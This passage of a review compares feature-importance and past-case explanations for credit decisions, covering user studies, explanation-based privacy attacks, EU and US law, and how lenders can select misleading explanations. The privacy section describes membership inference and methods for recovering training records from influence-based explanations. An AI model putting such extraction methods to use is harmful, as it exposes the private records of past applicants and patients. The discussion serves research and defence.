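| Model's prediction | Explanation | Correct answers alone | Correct answers with the model and explanation |
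|---|---|---|---|
| Right | LIME | 95 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Right | Similar cases | 88 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Wrong | LIME | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Wrong | Similar cases | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

The advantage of similar cases comes entirely from the wrong predictions. With LIME, participants gave only about half as many correct answers on these as they had given alone, while with similar cases they gave almost as many. So similar cases mostly kept the model's errors from misleading people, but did not make them better at catching errors than they had been without the model.

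Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory because the sample was small and the study focused on how people reason. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong more often than usual. On new data, their models were right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. If the cases had matched those rates, and participants had judged right and wrong predictions as well as they did in the study, they would have been correct 80.7% and 75.8% of the time with similar cases, about the same as the model alone. With LIME, they would have been correct about 73% of the time on both tasks. The claim that people with similar cases outperform the model therefore depends on how many errors the researchers included.

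A larger study on loan applications found that no type of explanation was clearly best. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most of whom had little experience with lending, to approve or reject eight applications, each listing eleven facts. One group worked without a model. A second saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: the three nearest training cases, SHAP contributions, an if-then rule, or three counterfactual explanations.

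Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant effect. Its p-value was 0.035, and they had set the threshold at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactual explanations came closer, with a p-value of 0.015, but also missed the threshold, while the nearest cases had no measurable effect. These results slightly favour feature importance over past cases. But each group had only about 48 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

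The model was wrong about three of the eight loans, and most participants who saw its predictions followed it on those three (72%, 73% and 85%). These percentages combine all the groups that saw the model, so they don't show which explanation best helped people avoid following wrong predictions.

A further analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones, and only counterfactual explanations stood out. Their coefficient for accuracy was +0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the prediction was right. In such a model, +0.87 would normally be the effect when the prediction was wrong, leaving an effect of only +0.03 when it was right. On this reading, counterfactual explanations helped people catch errors and did no harm when the prediction was right. Cau and Spano suggest instead that these explanations sometimes confused people when the model was right. They had not planned this analysis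 to test a hypothesis, so the evidence is tentative on either reading.

The model's reported confidence had a much clearer effect than the explanations. The odds that a participant followed a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the reported confidence was high. This helps only if the confidence is justified. Participants followed one wrong approval with high reported confidence 85% of the time, and 56% of them overruled a correct rejection, apparently because its reported confidence was low. Fresz and colleagues want directors to see a confidence estimate, but this study suggests that a good explanation might not make up for the harm caused by a poor estimate.

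### Past cases as a record of the model's mistakes

For each similar past case, Chen and colleagues showed both the model's prediction and the true answer, while Cau and Spano showed only the model's prediction.

Suppose the bank's model predicts that our applicant will default, and the officer sees two similar past borrowers for whom it made the same prediction. If the list also shows that both repaid, the officer has good reason to doubt the new prediction. Without the true outcomes, the two borrowers seem to confirm it.

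The counts from Chen and colleagues suggest that this made a large difference. For the 78 wrong predictions that participants saw with similar cases, the results were:

| Model's predictions for the two similar cases | Number of judgments | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong, one right | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

Most of the errors that people caught were therefore ones where they could see that the model had also been wrong about both similar cases. This never happened when the model was right about the present case, so in this study two failures were a reliable warning as well as an easy one to notice. Judging by what participants said while they worked, most of those who saw two failures became more confident in their own judgment and looked for reasons why the model had gone wrong.

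People did more than copy the answer from the most similar case. Copying would have made them right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions. When the model had failed on one of the two cases, they compared the facts more carefully to decide which case was closer. But they seldom caught the error this way, as the table shows.

To provide such a warning, a bank would have to show predictions from a version of the model that had not been trained on the listed records. Many models fit their training records almost perfectly, so the list would otherwise show few failures even when the model does badly on new applicants. The bank would also need true outcomes, which it doesn't have for the people it rejected.

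The way developers choose past cases can also hide signs that the model is unreliable. In a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, past cases did worse than feature importance at helping people follow right predictions and reject wrong ones. Wang and Yin showed only past cases that the model got right, always one with the same prediction as the present case and one with a different prediction. Chen and colleagues think people therefore saw no sign that the model was unreliable, and that the chosen cases may also not have been very similar to the present one. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' own counts, but they did not test it by hiding the model's failures from some participants.

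Gradient cosine would hide the warning too, since the cases it chooses tend to agree with the model.

Showing people past cases can even increase over-reliance on the model. Cau and Spano cite their 2023 experiment on stock-trading decisions. When the model was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with past cases than with feature importance or rules. A few matching cases can look like evidence that the model is usually right, especially next to a high confidence score.

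### How feature importance can hide an error

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, which gives some idea of why LIME made them worse at catching errors. In 18 instances, a participant had given the right answer alone but then followed a wrong prediction that came with a LIME explanation. In eight of these, the participant admitted having only a weak opinion and deferred to the model. In six, the participant found the explanation reasonable, although some had looked at only part of it. In the remaining four, the participant disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words were meaningless, but followed the model anyway.

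The last group is worrying for a plausibility check because those participants noticed the kind of oddity that feature importance is supposed to expose, but did not act on it. Others were wrong to act on an oddity. Six times, participants using LIME abandoned a correct answer that the model agreed with, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of one input. Participants shown similar cases never did this.

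The largest experiment on this question comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults and asked them to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant read five decisions made with the help of an algorithm and accepted or challenged each one. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

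Everyone saw the applicant's profile, along with one of four explanations:

- **All inputs:** every fact available to the algorithm, its source, and the average for past applicants.
- **Feature importance:** only the facts that the algorithm used for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- **Combination:** the feature-importance table with sources and averages added.
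- **Combination with rule:** the same table, followed by the exact rule that produced the decision.

None of the four showed an individual past case. An average of past applicants doesn't show what happened to any one of them, so the trial tests whether feature importance helps, but not whether past cases would help more.

The first column of results gives the share of correct judgments with all inputs listed, and the others give the difference from it in percentage points:

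| Decision | All inputs | Feature importance | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection based too much on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

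Feature importance helped people slightly in finding the wrong data. The explanation listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. Belton and colleagues suggest that the shorter table may have made this mismatch easier to see. Feature importance helped in the same way with the false missed payment in the loan example. The benefit was small, but there were only six facts to check and 92% of people found the error without any help. A model with a hundred inputs would be a better test of whether feature importance makes wrong data easier to find.

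The other two errors concerned the algorithm's reasoning, and feature importance made people worse at catching them. The tables in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) show how this could happen. One rejected applicant earned £180,000, had paid off all her credit and was using 11% of her limit, but she had one debt collection account. The table with all inputs showed these facts together. The feature-importance table had only one row, which listed the debt collection account as the most important fact and showed that it had lowered her chance of approval.

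The row was faithful, since the algorithm had used nothing else. A careful reader could still have asked why the algorithm didn't use such a high income, which was in the profile. But Belton and colleagues suspect that people checked only whether the decision followed from the algorithm's logic, not whether that logic made sense. The results for the rule support this. When the explanation added that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts, the share who challenged the decision fell from 71% to 59%. People can easily confirm that one is more than 0.5, and may then stop checking.

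The bank's loan formula has the same weakness because it ignores savings. The trial suggests that a list of the model's reasons can leave out such a gap and also distract the officer from it.

The table's design may have caused part of the harm. It left out every fact that the algorithm had not used, whereas a SHAP table usually lists all the inputs, including those with contributions near zero. Seeing £180,000 next to a contribution of zero might have prompted more people to object. The explanation also described importance in words, without numbers or a reference case. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against showing only the facts the algorithm used than against SHAP.

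The full list seems to have been more effective because it showed every fact or because it didn't give the algorithm's reasons, but the trial can't separate these two effects. The averages for past applicants were probably not the reason. The combination also included averages, though only for the facts the algorithm used, and people who saw it did no better than those who saw feature importance alone.

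Some of the "wrong" rejections may also not have been wrong. The applicants were hypothetical, and Belton and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicant whose income the algorithm ignored earned £280,000, but she also had a recent late payment, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit, so some people may have had a sensible reason to accept her rejection. The decision about the £180,000 applicant was more clearly wrong, and feature importance made a smaller difference for that applicant.

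People with the full list may simply have challenged more rejections of any kind. They accepted the correct rejection 94% of the time, which makes this less likely. But that was an easy case, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts, a low income and almost no credit left. A correct but borderline rejection would have been a better test of whether the full list also causes false alarms.

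### Understanding the model is different from checking it

In the FCA trial, people who saw feature importance caught fewer of the algorithm's errors but were better at naming the fact that mattered most for approval. Among them, 85% named it correctly, compared with 67% of those who saw the full list. This is unsurprising, since only the feature-importance explanations contained the answer. The result still shows that people can correctly learn what a model relies on without noticing that it relies on the wrong thing. On a question about the algorithm's role in the decision, the feature-importance group did worse, with about 41% correct compared with 46%.

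Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict what the model will do next. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) did this with a model that classified houses as high or low in value. They recruited members of the public online, 86 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants saw houses with the model's prediction and one of four explanations. They rated the explanation and then guessed how the model would classify a similar house.

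| Explanation | Average score for guessing the model's output | Average rating for confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.40 | 3.52 |
| Feature importance | 7.20 | 3.68 |
| Similar houses | 8.83 | 3.98 |
| Both | 8.56 | 3.98 |

Feature importance did significantly worse than no explanation. Similar houses did better than feature importance, but the scores for similar houses, both explanations together and no explanation did not differ significantly.

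This result is less surprising given the details of the two explanations. Adhikari and colleagues calculated importance without a sign, so their chart showed how much living area mattered but not whether a larger area raised or lowered the predicted value. Participants complained that they couldn't tell what change in a feature would alter the prediction. The other explanation listed five similar houses of high value and five of low value. Someone guessing the model's output for a new house could look for the closest match in the two lists. A chart with positive and negative values, like the contributions in the loan example, might have done better.

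Showing both kinds of explanation together improved neither the guesses nor the ratings compared with showing similar houses alone. Some participants liked the extra detail, but others felt overwhelmed and used only one part of the explanation.

Participants never had to decide whether the model was right, which is the main limitation for a plausibility check. If the model classified a mansion as low in value, someone who predicted this would get full credit. A loan officer with the same skill could predict every rejection the bank's formula would produce without asking whether any was a mistake.

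### Confidence and preference

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well an explanation works. In the FCA trial, 72% of those who saw the full list felt able to challenge a wrong decision. This rose to 78% among those who saw feature importance and 76% among those who saw either combination, although all three groups caught fewer errors overall than the full-list group. The gap between confidence and performance was widest for the explanation with the exact rule. People who saw it made the most mistakes, yet 78% of them thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw the full list.

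Similarly, participants in the house-price study gave feature importance higher ratings for transparency, sufficient information and confidence than no explanation, even though it made them worse at guessing the model's output.

In Chen and colleagues' study, eleven participants preferred LIME, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred LIME had made better decisions with similar cases. They liked LIME because it was quick to read and directed their attention. One participant who disliked the highlighted words said the highlighting made them "think less", which may describe the same effect.

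This complicates Fresz and colleagues' claim that feature importance is the simplest aid. The claim has some support if "simplest" means easiest to read. In Cau and Spano's study, too, participants found SHAP easier to understand than counterfactual explanations. But comparing past cases takes effort, which may help keep people alert, and an officer who finds an explanation easy may finish checking sooner.

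Other research cited by Chen and colleagues supports this. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people weigh the effort of working through an explanation against the ease of deferring to the model. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people slow down and think before accepting a prediction, but people found this less pleasant. A bank that asks its officers which kind of explanation they like therefore risks choosing one that helps them less. It could instead mix some past applications with known errors into their work and count how many errors they catch with each kind.

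### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because their participants differ in what they already know. To catch an error with feature importance, a loan officer has to compare the model's weighting of each feature with their own idea of what should matter. Someone who knows nothing about lending has no basis for objecting to a contribution of −6 for a short time in the job. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin found in 2022 that feature contributions did more than other explanations to help people understand a model and trust it appropriately, but only when people had some knowledge of the subject. The task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

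Past cases may be more useful to readers with little knowledge, since interpreting a visible failure of the model requires no expertise. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who did worst without the model were right 43.8% of the time without it and 52.5% of the time with similar cases. This improvement is weak evidence, because people selected for a bad result tend to do better the next time anyway. Their accuracy with similar cases was also below the model's 62.5%.

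People's knowledge helps them catch wrong decisions only if it differs from what the model has learned. In the same study, participants whose own answers often matched the model's tended to do worse with LIME, although the correlation was moderate and each task had only 13 participants. If a bank trains its model on the decisions of its own loan officers, those officers may overlook the same things as the model and find its reasons sensible.

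The form of the data also matters. LIME highlighted single words in the biographies, but participants judged the biographies by phrases, writing style and the kind of organisation mentioned. Similar biographies let them use all three. One participant guessed that someone was a psychologist, but changed the answer to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation. In the income task, with its fixed list of facts, participants were less likely to learn anything new from the similar cases. In Cau and Spano's loan study, three neighbours with eleven facts each give the reader 33 values to compare with the application.

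Pictures are easier to compare than tables because people can see many similarities at once. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw typical images of each class than when they saw feature-based explanations. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the images were, which made them compare the images. The result is encouraging for examples in general, but a typical image of a class differs from a past case chosen because it resembles the present one.

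Professional experience could change the results too. Chen and colleagues mention research on child welfare in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones did more of their own screening. The participants in the loan study and the FCA trial were members of the public, and those in Chen and colleagues' study knew a lot about machine learning but were not experts in the tasks. A director with twenty years in lending might resist a neat but incomplete explanation better than these participants did, but might also have less patience for reading past cases.

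These experiments also tested only similar past cases. Chen and colleagues, like Cau and Spano, chose cases by plain distance, while Adhikari and colleagues used a distance that gave more weight to the features that mattered to the model for nearby cases. None of them showed participants the training cases that most influenced the output, such as the borrower with four missed payments in the borrower example. The results therefore do not show how well influential cases would help people catch a wrong decision.

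## Which kind suits the person the decision is about?

A director examines a model's output before relying on it, but a rejected applicant reads the explanation after the bank has decided. She wants to contest the decision or find out how to get the loan next time. She also knows different things from the director. She knows whether she missed a payment and how long she has been in her job, but she has never seen the bank's other files and may know nothing about credit risk.

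This gives feature importance an early advantage. If the table lists a missed payment at −3, she can compare that with her bank statements. If the bank instead tells her about a past applicant who earned €60,000 and didn't get the loan, she can't check whether this person exists or whether other people like her got the loan.

The bank's interests also depend on who reads the explanation. A loan officer who finds an error saves the bank from a bad decision, but an applicant who finds one may draw it into a dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the most helpful explanation, and adversarial if the explainer and the reader have opposing interests. One of its adversarial examples is a customer who wants to contest a refused loan as discriminatory. The bank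 then has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest.

### Which explanations do people consider fair?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested how people in the UK react to four styles of explanation. They invented cases in which an algorithm had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion, and wrote the explanations themselves. These are the four versions for a driver who didn't qualify for her insurer's cheapest rate:

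- **Input influence:** a row of plus or minus signs for each factor, which is a rough form of feature importance.
- **Sensitivity:** a statement that she would have qualified if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night, which is a counterfactual explanation.
- **Case-based:** a description of one similar past customer, Claire, who had an accident in the following year.
- **Demographic:** the share of drivers in each of her groups who qualified, such as 29% of women.

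Binns and colleagues first interviewed 19 people in a lab, then ran an online experiment with 325 people. Each participant in the experiment saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. They rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether the algorithm had considered appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style of explanation affected only the ratings of the factors and, for loans, the ratings of the fairness of the process.

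Another 65 people saw all four styles for the same person, as if four lenders or four insurers had each turned that person down. This time the style affected the ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations consistently did worse than sensitivity explanations and sometimes worse than the other two styles.

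Someone who applies to a single bank sees one explanation, so the larger experiment is closer to her situation. It suggests that whether the bank explains its decision with past cases or feature importance would hardly change how fairly she feels it treated her. The smaller experiment is more relevant to someone who applies to several lenders and compares their letters. In the larger experiment, understanding a decision correlated only moderately with considering it fair (0.40).

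Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, repeated the comparison with explanations from a real model. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. It used the defendant's race, age, type of charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. In the version trained on the raw data, being African American raised a defendant's predicted risk. They trained a second version on data they had processed to reduce this bias, which lowered the weight for race from 0.177 to −0.036.

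The 160 participants, all US online workers, each judged six predictions explained in one of the same four styles. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. In two of the six cases, the raw-data model would have made a different prediction if the defendant had been of the other race.

Participants did notice real problems, giving lower ratings to the model trained on raw data and to cases in which race could change the prediction. They also rated case-based explanations lower than input-influence and demographic ones, but the p-values were 0.06 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. These differences appeared only after Dodge and colleagues adjusted for people's existing opinions about machine learning and about using race. Both studies therefore point against case-based explanations, but neither shows a strong effect for someone who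 sees only one style.

Sensitivity explanations best exposed the effect of race. Ratings fell sharply when participants read that the software would have predicted no reoffending if the defendant had been Caucasian, but only among those who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral. Input influence explanations separated the race-dependent cases from the others less well, but in this study they listed the model's general weights, which were the same for every defendant. They are therefore a poor stand-in for a SHAP table, which describes one person.

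### Did people dislike the format or notice weak evidence?

The two studies used very different case-based explanations. Binns and colleagues showed a single past customer. Dodge and colleagues looked for past defendants with exactly the same features and reported what percentage of them had the predicted outcome. They showed a single nearest case only if there was no exact match.

These percentages often gave the model's predictions little support. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the predicted outcome. For 24%, including some of the same cases, the share was between 45% and 55%.

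One participant called a prediction unfair because it compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. This is a good objection, because if 12 of 22 people reoffended, the true rate for such people could plausibly be from about a third to three quarters. The plus and minus signs of an input-influence explanation would not have shown the participant that the evidence was weak.

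The choice of cases probably made case-based explanations look worse than they would in practice. Race could change the prediction in only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases, but such cases made up a third of those participants saw. The raw-data model's average confidence in its predictions for them was 52%. They all lay close to the decision boundary, where the outcomes of past cases would naturally be divided.

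In the study by Binns and colleagues, the evidence was weak by design, because one customer's accident is a poor reason to expect another customer to have one. Participants asked how many previous customers the company had looked at, and pointed out that a past employee who performed badly might have had problems of his own.

Some people objected to judging anyone by what others had done. This objection applies to every model that learns from past cases, even if the bank explains it with feature importance. If the model learned its weights from past borrowers, the −6 for our applicant's short time in the job also depends on what those borrowers did, but the table doesn't show them. An explanation that shows past cases makes this dependence visible, so people who rate it low may be objecting to the model rather than the explanation.

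Part of the dislike seems to concern the format. Participants in both studies complained that they learned little from past cases about how the algorithm had reached its decision. To separate dislike of the format from dislike of weak evidence, researchers could explain the same prediction to some people with 95% of 500 identical cases and to others with 52% of 22. If only the second group objected, the format would not be the problem.

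Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that shows when a rejection is poorly supported, so a low fairness rating is not a defect for her. A bank that chose explanations by how fair they made its decisions seem would have a reason to avoid this kind.

### Showing applicants other people's records

Past cases are records about other people, who may not want the bank to show those records to a stranger. Removing the names may not hide who they are. Few people could be identified from an income, a job tenure and one missed payment, but someone who knows the person might recognise them from a file with 20 facts.

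Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how much both kinds of explanation reveal about the training data. Their basic test was membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained on the patients of one clinic, learning that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there.

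For feature importance, they mainly tested gradient-based explanations, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records affect the output less. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training data if its contributions are all small. This worked better than chance on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170, but failed on census data, records of diabetic patients and images.

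The same attack on LIME did no better than guessing. This is limited reassurance. LIME is slow, so Shokri and colleagues tested it with models trained on just 1,000 records, and at that size the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data. They suspect that LIME leaks less because it runs the model on artificial records, where the model's behaviour doesn't reflect what it has memorised. They also see this as a possible flaw, since an explanation of a model that memorised its training records should show the memorisation.

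SHAP can also leak private information. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes an attack that uses Shapley values to improve membership inference when the model reveals only its decision. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites research that reconstructed people's private inputs from their Shapley values. An applicant already knows her own inputs, so reconstruction matters mainly if someone else obtains her explanation.

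Influential cases leak much more, because they are training records. Shokri and colleagues submitted each training record to a logistic regression and checked whether it appeared among the most influential cases for its own prediction:

| Training data | Top case only | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Diabetic patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

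The attacker doesn't have to guess here, since a record that comes back must have been in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover the records without already having any. Random queries revealed few, because the same unusual records kept appearing. They therefore calculated which inputs would not be influenced by the records already found, and sent those next, so that a new record had to appear. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish pictures, but only about 4% of the 2,000 patients and 5% of the 2,000 census records. The method can find roughly as many records as the data has features, so it works best on data with very many features. Relative influence makes the lists more specific by showing different records for different people, but it would probably also expose more people.

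People with unusual records tend to be most at risk. All patients under ten appeared among the top five cases for their own prediction, compared with 63% of patients overall. The pattern was less uniform in the census data, where the figure was 40% for people of Asian or Pacific Islander origin but 16% for Black people, compared with 21% overall. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

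How serious this risk is for a bank depends on how much access an attacker has. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, warns against ranking attacks together when they assume different levels of access. To recover a whole file, an attacker must send many invented applications and read every explanation. A bank that sends one letter per real application faces less risk, but each letter still contains someone else's record. The bank could give ranges instead of exact values, or report only how many matching applicants repaid, as Dodge and colleagues did for reoffending. Both options protect past applicants but give our applicant less detail to use in an argument.

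### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Article 15(1)(h) lets them demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22(3) lets them ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The phrase "an explanation" appears only in a recital, which is not binding in the way the articles are.

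Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what this requires. The Court did so in part on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result could be enough.

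That last suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so the judgment supports this kind most clearly. Feature importance could also meet the standard if the bank explains what the numbers measure and which reference case it used. Past cases alone would probably fail, because they don't show how the bank used the applicant's data.

Past cases can still play a role under the judgment. If a company believes the information contains other people's personal data or trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A bank therefore can't rule out disclosure just by citing the privacy of its past customers.

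Article 22(3) doesn't specify a type of explanation, but an applicant can contest only what she knows about. In the earlier example with two errors in the file, the counterfactual explanation omitted the false missed payment, while feature importance listed it. The right to contest therefore seems better served by feature importance, or by a full list of inputs. The applicant could still use past cases as evidence, since she would have a strong argument if an identical applicant had got the loan.

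Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. A list of the most important inputs fits "main elements" better than a list of past cases does. Neither list explains the system's role. To explain that, the bank would have to describe how the system and its staff each contributed to the decision.

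The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so its formal date seems not to have changed. But it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the amendment appears to postpone those as well. An applicant probably can't count on Article 86 before December 2027.

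US credit law is more specific. A lender that refuses credit must state its actual principal reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders in practice give no more than four. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) still start from this requirement and the two official methods of selecting reasons, both of which resemble feature importance.

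The rule clearly favours feature importance, but in a weak form. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and doesn't have to say what would have changed the decision. A model might prefer people with two to four years in a job to people with more, so an applicant who reads only "length of employment" can't be sure whether to stay in her job or leave it. The lender can't cite past cases instead, because "similar applicants defaulted" doesn't identify anything about this applicant that counted against her.

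### Who chooses what the applicant sees?

An explanation with only a few facts is easier to read, but the lender has to decide which facts to include. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a new kind of power over the people the explanation is supposed to help.

Our applicant needs four more points. She could get them with two more years in the job or with €40,000 more income. If the bank tells her only about the smaller change, it has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year in the job. If it chooses €10,000, the extra income counts as four years, so waiting two years is the smaller change. If it chooses €25,000, the extra income counts as only 1.6 years, so the bank tells her to earn more. Both statements are true, but if she gets only the second, she won't learn that she could wait instead.

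The advice could even hurt her. Suppose she follows it by finding a new job that pays €90,000. Her time in the job falls to zero, so her score is 9 + 0 − 3 = 6, and the bank rejects her again. Barocas and colleagues warn that when an explanation omits a fact, people also don't learn that they must not change it.

A lender can use the same freedom for its own benefit. It might tell her what change would get her an expensive loan but not what would get her a cheap one. If it lists only facts that people can easily change, it can also hide that the decision depended mostly on something they can't, such as race. Offering many alternatives would reduce this problem, but Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, because enough alternatives would reveal the model.

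Bordt and colleagues show how much room there is for such choices. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In one of their SHAP examples, switching the reference cases from one group of people to the whole dataset moved almost all the importance from one input to another.

The loan formula can be manipulated this way too. The missed payment's contribution drops from −3 to 0 if the reference applicant had also missed one. A bank that wanted to avoid questions about its payment records could choose such a reference applicant, and all the numbers it reported would still be true.

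Whoever explains the decision also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. On another dataset, SHAP explanations of an accurate classifier were hard to tell apart from those of one trained on random labels.

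They conclude that no method can establish which of two reasonable explanations is correct, so an applicant can't prove that the bank chose its explanation unfairly. This shows only that banks could manipulate explanations. Regulators could make that harder by requiring each bank to fix its method and reference case in advance. The bank could still pick a convenient method, but it would have to use the same one for every applicant.

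Neither Barocas and colleagues nor Bordt and colleagues examine past cases, but the explainer has at least as much freedom in choosing which of those to present. If 12 of 22 identical defendants reoffended, someone defending a high-risk prediction can accurately describe one of the 12, and someone attacking it can accurately describe one of the other 10. In the earlier example with the nurse and the waiter, the choice of units determined whether the nearest case was an approval or a rejection.

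This kind of selection is also harder for the applicant to detect. She can compare the inputs in a feature-importance table with her own papers and notice that her savings are missing, but she can't notice a missing past case because she doesn't know who else is in the file. A bank that expects a dispute has little reason to show her the one person just like her who got the loan. She could rely more on past cases if a court or regulator chose them, or if the bank had to report how many people matched her and what happened to all of them.

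Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. This makes sense for a regulator, but an applicant usually has only the bank's letter. The safest letter for her would start with every fact the bank used and its value, since that leaves the bank the least choice about what to show. The full list also helped people catch the most errors in the Financial Conduct Authority's trial. If the bank adds the contributions, the reference case and the pass mark, she can also see which facts are worth disputing first.

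## What can past cases reveal that feature importance cannot, and can the two be combined?

Feature importance describes how the model used the applicant's facts, but not where the model's rules came from or what happened to other people. An officer who relies on it can therefore miss a mistake in the training records, an applicant unlike anyone the model has learned from, or a decision that treats two similar people differently. Fresz and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that data attributions might be more helpful for tracing errors.

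### A wrong training record

The bank in the earlier example predicts its loss from missed payments alone. It had three past borrowers, predicted a loss of €1,760 for an applicant with one missed payment, and rejected her because its limit was €1,500. Suppose a clerk had typed a loss of €8,000 for the borrower with four missed payments when the real loss was €4,000. With the right figure, θ is (1 + 4 + 16) / 21 = 1, the predicted loss is €1,000, and the bank approves her.

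Feature importance would not expose the typing error. It would attribute the full €1,760 to her one missed payment, compared with someone who has never missed one. She did miss that payment, and the figure accurately reflects the model, so the officer would find nothing to correct. A list of influential cases would put the borrower with the €8,000 loss at the top, and the officer could look up his file.

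Koh and Liang created a comparable fault in their hospital data. The training records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen. For one of these predictions, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential record. The model's weights showed the fault less clearly, because 14 of its 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

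This experiment didn't test SHAP. A SHAP table for the child might well have listed age near the top, but it could not have shown that the model's predictions for children were based on four patients.

### A fault spread over many records

Influential cases are less useful when no single record looks wrong. Suppose a software fault at one branch recorded many repaid loans as defaults, and the model learned to rate everyone who applies there as a higher risk. An officer who reads five influential records with 20 facts each may not notice that they all came from the same branch.

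Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, studied misleading patterns of this kind in text. They combined the two kinds of explanation as follows:

1. Find the training records with the most influence on the prediction.
2. For each word in those records, calculate how much the record's influence would change if the word changed slightly.
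3. Highlight the words with the largest effect, or count which words come up most often across the influential records.

In the bank's case, the highlighting would fall on the branch in one record after another.

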